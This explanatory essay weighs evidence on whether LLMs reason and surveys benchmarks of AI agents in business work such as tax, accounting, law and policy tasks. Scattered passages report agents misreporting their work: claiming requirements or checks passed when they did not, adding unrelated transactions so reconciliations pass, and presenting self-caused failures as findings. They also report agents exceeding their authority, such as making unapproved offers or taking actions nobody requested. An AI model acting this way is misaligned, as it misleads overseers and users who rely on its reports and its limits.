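Kambhampati explains these results by proposing that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that describing the steps before giving the solution is much harder for an LLM than guessing the solution. He therefore thinks the chain of thought makes a good answer more likely, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. This would explain why dots and shuffled logs can help. He also thinks it explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where checkable answers provide plenty of training examples to imitate.

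Kambhampati and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct solution more likely. This description is compatible with reasoning, because a correct derivation would also do this. Models' progress in mathematics and programming does not show whether they reason either, since a model that learned real inference from checkable answers would improve in the same fields.

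Evidence that a large model does as well with the chain from a similar problem as with its own would favour retrieval. An answer that follows exactly from an altered step would count against it. GPT-4o mini's answer of 27 buttons is a small example, because 27 is half of the false 54 in the text. Memory or a fresh look at the question would have favoured 28. New results such as the unit distance proof are also hard to explain as retrieval.

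Two findings would support Sébastien Bubeck's view that the models reason as a person would. One would be that current models keep to the logic when the wording or size of a problem changes. The other would be that altering a step changes their answers as logic requires. A model's failure to mention a hint would not refute him, because people are also poor at reporting what influenced them. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 study showing that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they reached a decision.

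*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends a weaker claim, that imitating human steps is itself a form of reasoning because it can produce new information. On this view, even Kambhampati's account might describe a kind of reasoning, and the disagreement is again about what "reasoning" means.

Melanie Mitchell argues that chain of thought works, but that the text is not necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed. The hint experiments support her doubt about faithfulness, and Nemotron's shorter chains support her claim about length. She would be wrong only if the newest models' chains included nearly every influence on their answers and removing almost any step made the answers worse. Her view applies less to long arithmetic, where the written numbers do affect the result even if the text omits other influences.

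The evidence so far fits Mitchell's position best, but it comes mostly from open models and small ones. None of these experiments covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Outsiders can't run the most informative tests on those models, because the tests require reading and editing the raw chains. The companies could run them, for instance by swapping the chains of two similar problems and checking whether the answers change with them.

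## Which business tasks need sound inference, and which need only good text?

An insurer that can't use the chain of thought as a record of the model's reasons has to check the output itself, and how hard that is depends on the task. A manager can tell in seconds whether a greeting to customers reads well, but someone has to reread the policy and the claim file to tell whether the model was right to refuse a claim.

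### Sorting tasks by two questions

A company can sort its uses of LLMs by whether the output must follow from specific rules or facts, and whether a reader would spot errors at a glance. If no rule or fact constrains the output, good text is enough. If the output is constrained but errors are obvious, the model only has to be right often enough to save time, because readers will catch its mistakes. Sound inference matters most when the output is constrained and errors are hard to see.

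| Task | What the output must follow from | Can a reader see an error at a glance? |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | Little, apart from facts about the product | Mostly |
| Translation | The original text | Only someone who reads both languages |
| Meeting summary | What people said | Only someone who attended |
| Scheduling | Calendars, working hours, other constraints | Often |
| Software change | The requirements and the existing code | Sometimes |
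| Refund decision | The refund policy and the customer's record | No |
| Tax return | Tax law and the taxpayer's figures | No |
| Month-end accounts | Transactions and accounting rules | Rarely |
| Contract review | The contract and the client's requirements | No |
| Legal research | Statutes and court decisions | Only a specialist |

Marketing copy comes closest to needing only good text. A slogan doesn't have to be logically valid, and anyone can see if it is dull. Translations and summaries have to match a source, but each sentence usually depends on only one or two sentences of it, so they require little deduction. Their errors are dangerous when the reader can't check the source. A translation that drops a "not" looks perfect to a customer who doesn't know the original language, and a summary that lists the wrong person for a task misleads a colleague who missed the meeting.

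Scheduling is a planning problem, so it requires deduction, but a double-booked room shows up in the calendar, and a program can check the plan. In software, a crash reveals a mistake, but a misread requirement can go unnoticed because the program still runs.

In the remaining tasks, errors look like correct answers. Accounts offer a partial check, since debits and credits must balance, but they also balance when an expense is recorded in the wrong month. In a contract review, the usual danger is an omission, because a list of three risky clauses doesn't show that the review missed a fourth.

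An answer can mislead by omission even if everything in it is true. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, opens with the case of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Sellers in the US can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly answered that both dates met this requirement. It did not mention that Anna would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, because the five years before any later sale would include less than two years of residence. If her planned sale fell through and she sold after that, she could lose the exclusion.

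LLMs are not much better than a hurried reader at spotting such errors. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) had AI agents spend simulated workdays in an organisation, then asked five models to grade the results without a checklist. Four of the five missed more than half of the failed runs.

Whether an error gets noticed also depends on who is reading. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that senior accountants who use AI step in when the system's confidence drops, while junior staff are more likely to accept its output even when it is marked as uncertain. A company therefore can't assume a task is safe just because some employee could catch a mistake.

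### Early gains where text was the product

Models helped with writing before they could reason reliably. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and other professionals from the same occupations rated their texts 18% higher. The weaker writers gained the most.

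People could complete these short tasks from the instructions alone, without looking up a company's prices or applying its rules, so almost all the work was writing a good draft. The experiment shows how much a model can help when good text is enough, but it provides no evidence about the tasks in the lower half of the table.

Customer support has more rules, but in the best-known study human agents decided what to send to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) analysed data from 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. Some of them had a tool, based on a model from the GPT-3 family, that suggested replies during live chats, which they could edit or ignore. Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best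 agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. One likely reason is that the tool had learned from past chats how the best agents worked, so it helped newcomers more.

### The consultants who trusted a wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group that compared both kinds of task. The experiment randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

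About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe for an underserved market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, planning a launch and writing marketing text. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an initial test improved by 43%, and the others by 17%.

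The other half received a business case in which they had to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a detail in the interviews changed what the figures meant. Anyone who read the spreadsheet alone would probably choose the wrong brand, so the right answer depended on noticing the conflict and working out which evidence to trust.

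Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and only about 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting. The introduction may have lowered accuracy by making consultants more confident in the tool. Yet graders rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly than those written without AI, whether or not the advice was correct.

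Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the business case because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the result does not show how often such cases come up in consulting. It is better evidence of how people respond to the model's errors. Most of the consultants could solve the problem by themselves, but many still accepted GPT-4's fluent wrong answer in their own field.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with a reasoning model. In it, 127 law students completed six legal tasks with o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools made the students much more productive and improved the quality of most of their work. But the students with o1-preview produced more invented material, while those with Vincent AI, which looks up sources before answering, produced about as much as those without AI. As in the consultants' reports, work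 done with this stronger model was better overall but contained hidden errors.

Models working alone still can't reliably combine financial evidence. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of core research tasks for financial analysts, the best model in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 69.47%. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two points of it. At that level, an analyst has to check every report, which reduces the time saved.

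### Applying company policy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow such claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew to Toronto for a grandmother's funeral, and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

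In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also held that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

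The chatbot's reply was clear, polite and on topic, so it met the standard of good text. The chat took place in the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program, but the tribunal's reasoning applies equally to an LLM.

A family of benchmarks tests whether models can apply such policies. The first was *τ-bench* (2024), from the customer-service company Sierra. In each task, an LLM plays a customer who talks to the agent under test. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records, such as orders or bookings. According to *Counsel* (2026), a program then compares the final database with the correct one and checks whether the agent passed on required information, such as a price.

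In some tasks the agent has to refuse. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the later version, τ²-bench, includes both requests that break the policy and requests that call for a correct action. Suppose an airline refunds a ticket only if the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking, holds a business-class ticket or has insurance that covers the reason. A customer who bought an uninsured economy ticket last week says that another employee already promised a refund. None of the three conditions holds, and the promise doesn't count under the policy, so the agent must refuse. If it issues the refund, its decision is invalid, however sympathetic and well written its reply is.

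Models have improved steadily on these tests. On the 115 retail tasks of the original version, GPT-4o scored 62.61%, o1 71.30% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.17%, according to the public leaderboard *TAU-bench Retail*. By 2026 leading models routinely passed more than 80% of tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sets. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page now uses the airline set to compare companies that host models, on the grounds that its scores no longer reveal much about the models' ability. Sierra has also corrected faulty tasks that users found, so some older failures may have been caused by errors in the test.

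For a short policy that fits in the prompt, models are therefore good enough to prepare a decision for an employee to approve, but not to decide alone if a wrong refund matters. A model that passes 80% of tasks still fails one in five customers. The tests may also miss errors like Air Canada's, since an agent can misstate a policy without changing any record. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) addresses this by auditing what an agent did separately from what it said about the policy.

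Real companies have far more rules than a prompt of a few pages can hold. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a fictional bank with about 700 linked documents on its products and internal procedures. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a task requires information from 18.6 documents on average, and some take 33 tool calls. In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit. The policies on these requests affect each other, so the agent has to find both, notice the interaction, handle the requests in the right order and later refuse a claim that contradicts the policy.

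When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks on a single try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. Even when Sierra gave the models the documents they needed, the best score was only about 40%, so the remaining failures must have come from misapplying the rules or mishandling the conversation and the tools. Many models also took the right action and then added one the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as replacing a card.

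GPT-5.5 nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. If it had a 37.4% chance of solving every task on each try, it would solve only about 2% of them four times in a row, but it solved 20.6%.

### Whole workdays

An employee who handles refund requests one at a time must also remember yesterday's promise and notice when today's order changes it. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests this in 56 simulated companies. In each, an agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It must handle routine duties and advance a project that includes work only other departments can do, while new events keep changing its priorities. A program checks the outcome and counts the day as solved only if the agent met every obligation and did nothing the rules prohibit.

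Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%, so in December 2026 the choice of model mattered more here than on the older τ-bench tasks. A day counts as failed if the model misses one duty, so the score doesn't measure how much useful work a model did on the days it failed. An employer might well accept a day with one small omission, but perhaps not one with a prohibited payment.

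The tasks in CoworkerBench are technically easy, and their difficulty comes from dealing with other people. Its 100 workdays cover 60 occupations. In one, the agent is a programming director at a television station who has to deal with a network broadcast that displaces a local show. Under a contract in its files, the agent may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one run and broke it in two others, once trying to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

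Astra, the best agent, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters, such as producing a correct schedule, and 69.7% of those that depended on their relationships with other people. A longer chain of thought reduced the agents' failures to take a necessary action by 30%, but it reduced their failures to hold back, such as making promises they had no authority to make, by only 10%.

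Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent did better than they did on everything except discretion, where the two were about equal. The agents' scores are also somewhat lower than they would be on a random sample of office work, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed during development.

In software work too, agents can do most of a job without finishing it. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested agents on 101 programming assignments in simulated companies, with the requirements spread across colleagues and records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that a finished change should pass, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When given all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no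 more assignments, so missing information explains only some of the failures.

Of the requirements that the agents reported as done, 31% failed their tests, and a manager who read only the reports would not notice. Software has an advantage over refund decisions because a company can test a change before relying on it, but someone has to write tests that cover the requirements.

### Tax returns and month-end accounts

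In a tax return or a set of accounts, a wrong figure usually makes the figures calculated from it wrong too, and the total looks as tidy as a correct one.

For *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock, Molisee and colleagues at the tax software company Column Tax gave four models all the data for 51 fairly simple US income tax returns and compared the results with those of a conventional tax program. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81.22% of the lines right but only 32.35% of the returns. Often a single mistake had carried through the lines below it.

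Some of these mistakes were small. In one case, Claude Opus 4 had to calculate a head of household's tax on $26,000 of taxable income. It added 10% of the first $16,550 to 12% of the remaining $9,450 and got $2,789. The arithmetic was correct, and most people would describe income tax this way, but below $100,000 the official instructions require a printed table, which gives $2,792 for all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050. The table uses the middle of that range, and 12% of the extra $25 is the $3 difference. When Bock and colleagues accepted lines within $5 of the right figure, Gemini's share of correct returns rose to 51.96%.

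Other mistakes began earlier in the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty threshold ($15,060 instead of $14,580) in a form for a health insurance credit. This led to further errors in that form, in a second form that uses its result, and in the tax return itself.

Models are now much more accurate on the rules. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests them on 18 tax and benefit amounts for each of 100 US households and compares their answers with those of PolicyEngine's own program. On 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol matched the program exactly 95.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 93.7%, and GPT-5.5, from April, 88.2%. GPT-6 Luna scored 92.1% and cost about a fifth of a cent per household.

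This is good enough for a first estimate of what a family might owe or receive, but not for filing, where every amount has to be right. If each of the 18 amounts had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 18 would be right for only about 40% of households. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher. The conventional program makes such errors only if its code is wrong.

Accounts are harder because the errors carry over from month to month. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January for a year of insurance. The accountant should record $1,000 as an expense each month. If a model records the full amount in January, that month's profit is $11,000 too low and each later month's is $1,000 too high, even though the books still balance.

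The software company Penrose tested this in *AccountingBench* (2025) by having models close the books of a real business every month for a year. The strongest models, Grok 4 and those from the Claude 4 family, stayed within about 5% of a professional accountant's figures in the first months, but were off by more than 15% by the end of the year. When a balance did not match the bank's, models sometimes looked for unrelated transactions to cover the difference, which satisfied the check but made the accounts worse.

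*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason why the work is hard. An agent can calculate a figure correctly, lose track of it a few steps later, and then enter a wrong amount in the books. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports results from this newer test, whose 160 tasks are set at month-end in ten fictional businesses. Accountants wrote the tasks and the criteria for each. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

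Getting a task completely right was much rarer. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of tasks at least once in eight tries, the highest share of any model. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks, about four, in all eight tries. The highest score on Mercor's public leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is now 71.5%, but that page lists 100 tasks, so the two figures may not be comparable. At either level, an accountant has to check every entry because nothing marks the wrong ones.

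Sorting single transactions into categories, such as travel or office supplies, is much easier because one mistake doesn't affect the next decision. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* describes a test on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that five of 13 general-purpose models did better than outsourced accountants, the first such models to do so. Digits' own competing product scored 97.8%, and the best general-purpose model scored 17 points lower, or 11 points lower with more information about the business. Digits had reason to make its rivals look weak, so its finding that some of them beat accountants is more believable than its product's lead over them.

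### Contracts and case law

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Anyone can catch this kind of error by looking up the case. It is harder to notice that a real case has been overruled or doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

Legal publishers responded with tools that search their databases before the model answers, and some advertised them as free of invented citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

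In one answer, the LexisNexis tool described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although in 2022 the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the decision that set out the test. The tool's database search had correctly found that the test came from *Casey*, but the tool still had to infer from the later decision that the test no longer applied. The inference is short, and a specialist would notice the mistake immediately, but a tenant or small business owner who asked a similar question about their own case would not.

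Newer systems do better, at least on questions with a clear answer. In late 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal research tools with practising lawyers on 200 questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. That is good enough for a first answer that a lawyer then checks, since the lawyer would have to check a junior colleague's work too, but not for a client to rely on alone, because even a system averaging 78% gives some plainly wrong answers.

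Contract work divides in a similar way. In an earlier report, from February 2025, Vals AI found that the best tool scored 94.8% on answering questions about a document, where the answer is in the text. On redlining, or marking the changes a contract needs, lawyers scored about 80% and the best tool 65%. Redlining requires a reviewer to compare each clause with what the client requires, work out the consequences, and notice what is missing. These scores are nearly two years old, so current models would probably do better, though missing clauses are still as hard to spot.

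## Does reasoning matter more than text generation in practical use?

People who say that reasoning matters more than text generation may mean that most of the useful work LLMs do today depends more on sound inference than on good prose. Or they may mean that companies would now gain more from better inference than from better prose, because the prose is already good. The second claim could be true even if most of today's use relied on prose. Similarly, a hotel whose guests come for its comfortable beds would gain more from fixing an unreliable boiler than from buying better beds.

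### How small errors add up

The best argument for the claim comes from work in which one mistake spoils the result, as it did in GPT-4's long multiplications. If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole task is right is

P(all right) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task correctly about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If a check after each step catches and corrects 90% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the success rate for the whole task rises to about 96%.

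| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

Small errors harm prose less than they harm a multi-step calculation. If each sentence of a 20-sentence sales letter has a 2% chance of being clumsy, the average letter contains 0.4 clumsy sentences, and few customers will notice. Halving that rate barely improves the letter. In a 20-step tax calculation with a 2% chance of error at each step, halving the error rate raises the share of correct results from 67% to 82%.

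### When the formula misleads

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of its tasks, but only 80% of steps right on the other 10%, which are of a kind it doesn't understand. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes about 90% of its 20-step tasks, not the 67% it would complete if errors were independent. However, its failures are on the kind of task it doesn't understand, so running the model again seldom helps.

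The n in the formula should count the conclusions that the result relies on, not everything an agent does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult changes to unfamiliar software. The median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model, and had little relation to the models' scores. If every step had to be right and each had a 98% chance, an agent that took 33 steps would succeed about half the time and one that took 166 steps less than 4% of the time. The formula doesn't fit here because many steps only open a file or run a test, and a test can expose an earlier mistake.

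A checker can also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In CoworkerBench, one LLM graded all the agents, and Barres and colleagues warn that its errors may correlate with the agents' errors. In the runs that people reviewed, whenever the grader was wrong, it was too lenient. If shared blind spots reduced the share of errors caught from 90% to 50%, the success rate on the 20-step task would fall from 96% to 82%.

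### Accuracy against presentation

The formula shows why inference could matter more, but not whether it does in ordinary professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average and produced work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Other experts then compared each model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled.

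Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks OpenAI published. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. It stood out for appearance, such as the layout of its slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, meaning that it followed instructions carefully and calculated correctly. The model with the better presentation therefore beat the more accurate one, which counts against the claim that reasoning matters more than text generation. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own app to use its file-creation feature.

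The experts' reasons for rejecting work are more favourable to the claim. Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, some of which were easy to fix. Prompting GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting raised its win rate by about five percentage points. More reasoning effort also improved the results of GPT-5 and o3.

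Most of the errors did little harm. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to judge GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's, the most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A company that cares about average quality can tolerate this, but has to worry about the catastrophic errors if it acts on every answer.

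These results are more than a year old, and all the models have successors. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval no longer suits current models because its tasks predate capable agents. On their test, published in November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. They designed the test to be hard, so it doesn't show how well models do everyday work.

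### Why agents fail at whole jobs

An agent may fail at a long job because of faulty inference, but it may also lack specialist knowledge, forget a request, lack information that nobody gave it, or have trouble with its tools. GDPval's tasks came with all the necessary information. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* likewise notes that models did worse in occupations that involve inferring what a client has left unsaid.

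*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that experts contributed from their own work, in 55 fields from radiology to game design. In results published in June 2026, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the hardest ones. The researchers also had one LLM write a report on each of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs and another sort the reports by cause. The last column of the table is an estimate based on how the study defines each cause, not one of its results.

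| Cause of failure | Share | Would better inference help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method, or ignored a stated constraint | 30% | Sometimes |
| Missing specialist knowledge | 25% | Rarely |
| Stopped early or left something out | 17% | Rarely |
| Output in the wrong format or place | 10% | Rarely |
| Faulty logic, calculation or data processing | 8% | Usually |
| Invented data or results | 6% | Rarely |
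| Trouble with graphical software | 4% | No |

On these figures, faulty inference caused between 8% and 38% of the failures, depending on how many of the wrong methods came from bad reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge is the main obstacle, because failures of understanding and of approach make up about three quarters of the total. But the instructions for sorting the reports excluded wrong methods that came from a lack of knowledge, so only the 25% clearly supports that conclusion.

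Scores on this test have risen since June, but the published numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 59.3% for the new model, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 fully solved 22.0% of the tasks, so OpenAI's figures probably include credit for partly solved tasks.

In SWE-CoWork's software assignments, agents have to gather requirements from colleagues. Xuan found that Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. The German trade article *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes part of this gap to colleagues sometimes asking Opus to wait. In 153 of 450 such cases, it never asked again. It also stopped in 49 runs while work was still open. An agent needs little logic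 to avoid these mistakes, but it does need to keep a list of what is outstanding.

Other failures happened while Opus was writing the code. Cornelißen reports that Opus had the relevant requirement for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to one. Some of these failures may be errors of inference, since a programmer has to work out how a change affects the rest of the code. Others may be slips or forgotten details.

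The 31% failure rate among requirements reported as done also helps explain why Opus finished so few assignments. If requirements failed independently at that rate, an assignment with seven requirements would be completely right about 7% of the time. Opus completed 7 of the 101 assignments. The match is partly luck, because the assignments differ in size and errors cluster.

Models can also misreport their own work. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 60 tasks written by senior engineers, who deliberately left the requests incomplete. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed 31% to 34% of them. One unsupported claim, such as saying that a check had succeeded when nobody had run it, could fail an otherwise strong attempt. Good prose does harm in these cases because it makes the unsupported claim more convincing.

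Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand over parts of his job to AI agents in February 2026. The agents failed every task. Epoch later extended the experiment to tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

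One of the failures was a clear error of inference. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. In another failure, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and crammed so much into the chart that it communicated nothing clearly, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. That failure had nothing to do with inference. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch already uses AI for part of one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

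### What companies buy

According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), the average number of reasoning tokens used per customer organisation rose about 320-fold in the year to late 2025. OpenAI takes this as a sign that companies are building more intelligent models into their products.

The figure comes from the seller and may be a poor measure of value. Reasoning models were a few months old at the start of that year, so the growth began from almost nothing. Tokens measure how much the models write, not how often customers need them to reason. A few heavy users can also raise the average a great deal, and OpenAI reports that nearly 200 organisations have each processed more than a trillion tokens.

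Other figures from OpenAI seem more mixed. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 14% had never used reasoning. Customer service and content generation made up about 20% of the activity from programs that call OpenAI's models directly. Workers who reported saving the most time used advanced features more, including the reasoning version of GPT-5, but enthusiastic users may both try more features and give higher estimates of time saved.

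JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has data from outside the AI labs. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains products. A third of the sessions had at least three messages from the user. In those sessions, engineers asked for new code, but they also asked questions about existing code, requested plans and reviews, and had the agent run things, often switching between these within a session. Explaining or reviewing code correctly requires working out what it does, so these requests support the claim that reasoning matters more than text generation, at least for programmers.

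### Where good text is enough

Outside programming, much of the demand is for text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing was the most common work use of ChatGPT's consumer version, at about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two thirds of the writing requests were to change text the user had supplied, for instance by editing or translating it. Users who supply the text know what it should say and can usually judge the result at once.

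If checking is that cheap, it hardly matters how the model arrived at its answer. A person who needs a headline can ask for ten and pick the best one without caring how the model thought of it. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula that makes the role of checking more exact. An expert asks a model for a result, reviews it, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

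T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the review time, w the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H the time the expert would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, but it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the process took longer than if the expert had never used the model.

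The formula also shows that reasoning matters little where checking is quick but a lot where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If the review took 10 minutes instead of 109, GPT-5 would make the process about 1.5 times as fast despite failing most of the time. If the review still took 109 minutes, even a model that was always right would make the process only about 3.6 times as fast. Larger gains require people to stop reviewing every result, which they can do only if errors have minor consequences or the model is very dependable.

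Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also makes the models look worse than they were, because it treats work judged worse than an expert's as useless, although many of those results were usable.

### What reasoning costs

GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens at OpenAI's list price, so a reasoning chain of 15,000 tokens costs 75 cents. If such a chain lowers the error rate on some task from 5% to 2%, then 100 chains cost $75 and prevent three errors, so reasoning is worth the price if an error costs more than $25. A wrongly refused insurance claim easily costs more than that. An awkward product description doesn't, and a company that writes a million of them a year would pay $750,000 for a benefit that few customers would notice.

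Spending more time or money doesn't always produce better work, either. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested agents on finding and fixing faults in interactive software. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of the tasks and Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%, but Grok averaged 12 minutes per task and Qwen averaged 102. On Agents' Last Exam, an agent using GPT-5.5 averaged 45.8% for $326 in total, while Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's agent software averaged 40.5% for $2,402. Titov found that splitting programming tasks into several requests roughly doubled the cost without a consistent gain in tasks solved.

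These comparisons are weak evidence against the value of reasoning itself, because they mostly compare different models or different ways of using them. When Patwardhan and colleagues raised one model's effort setting, its work improved. The comparisons do show that the number of tokens a company buys is a poor guide to how much good reasoning it gets.

### From better answers to profits

Even a model that reasons well may not make a company much money. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, reviews several business surveys. In a McKinsey survey from November 2025, 39% of companies reported that AI had raised their operating profit, and most of these attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. That survey also counted AI other than LLMs. In a Wharton School survey, 74% of respondents reported a positive return on generative AI, but one of its authors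 told Schatsky that this is best read as reflecting the "vibe". The surveys agree more on the fact that gains vary than on how large they are.

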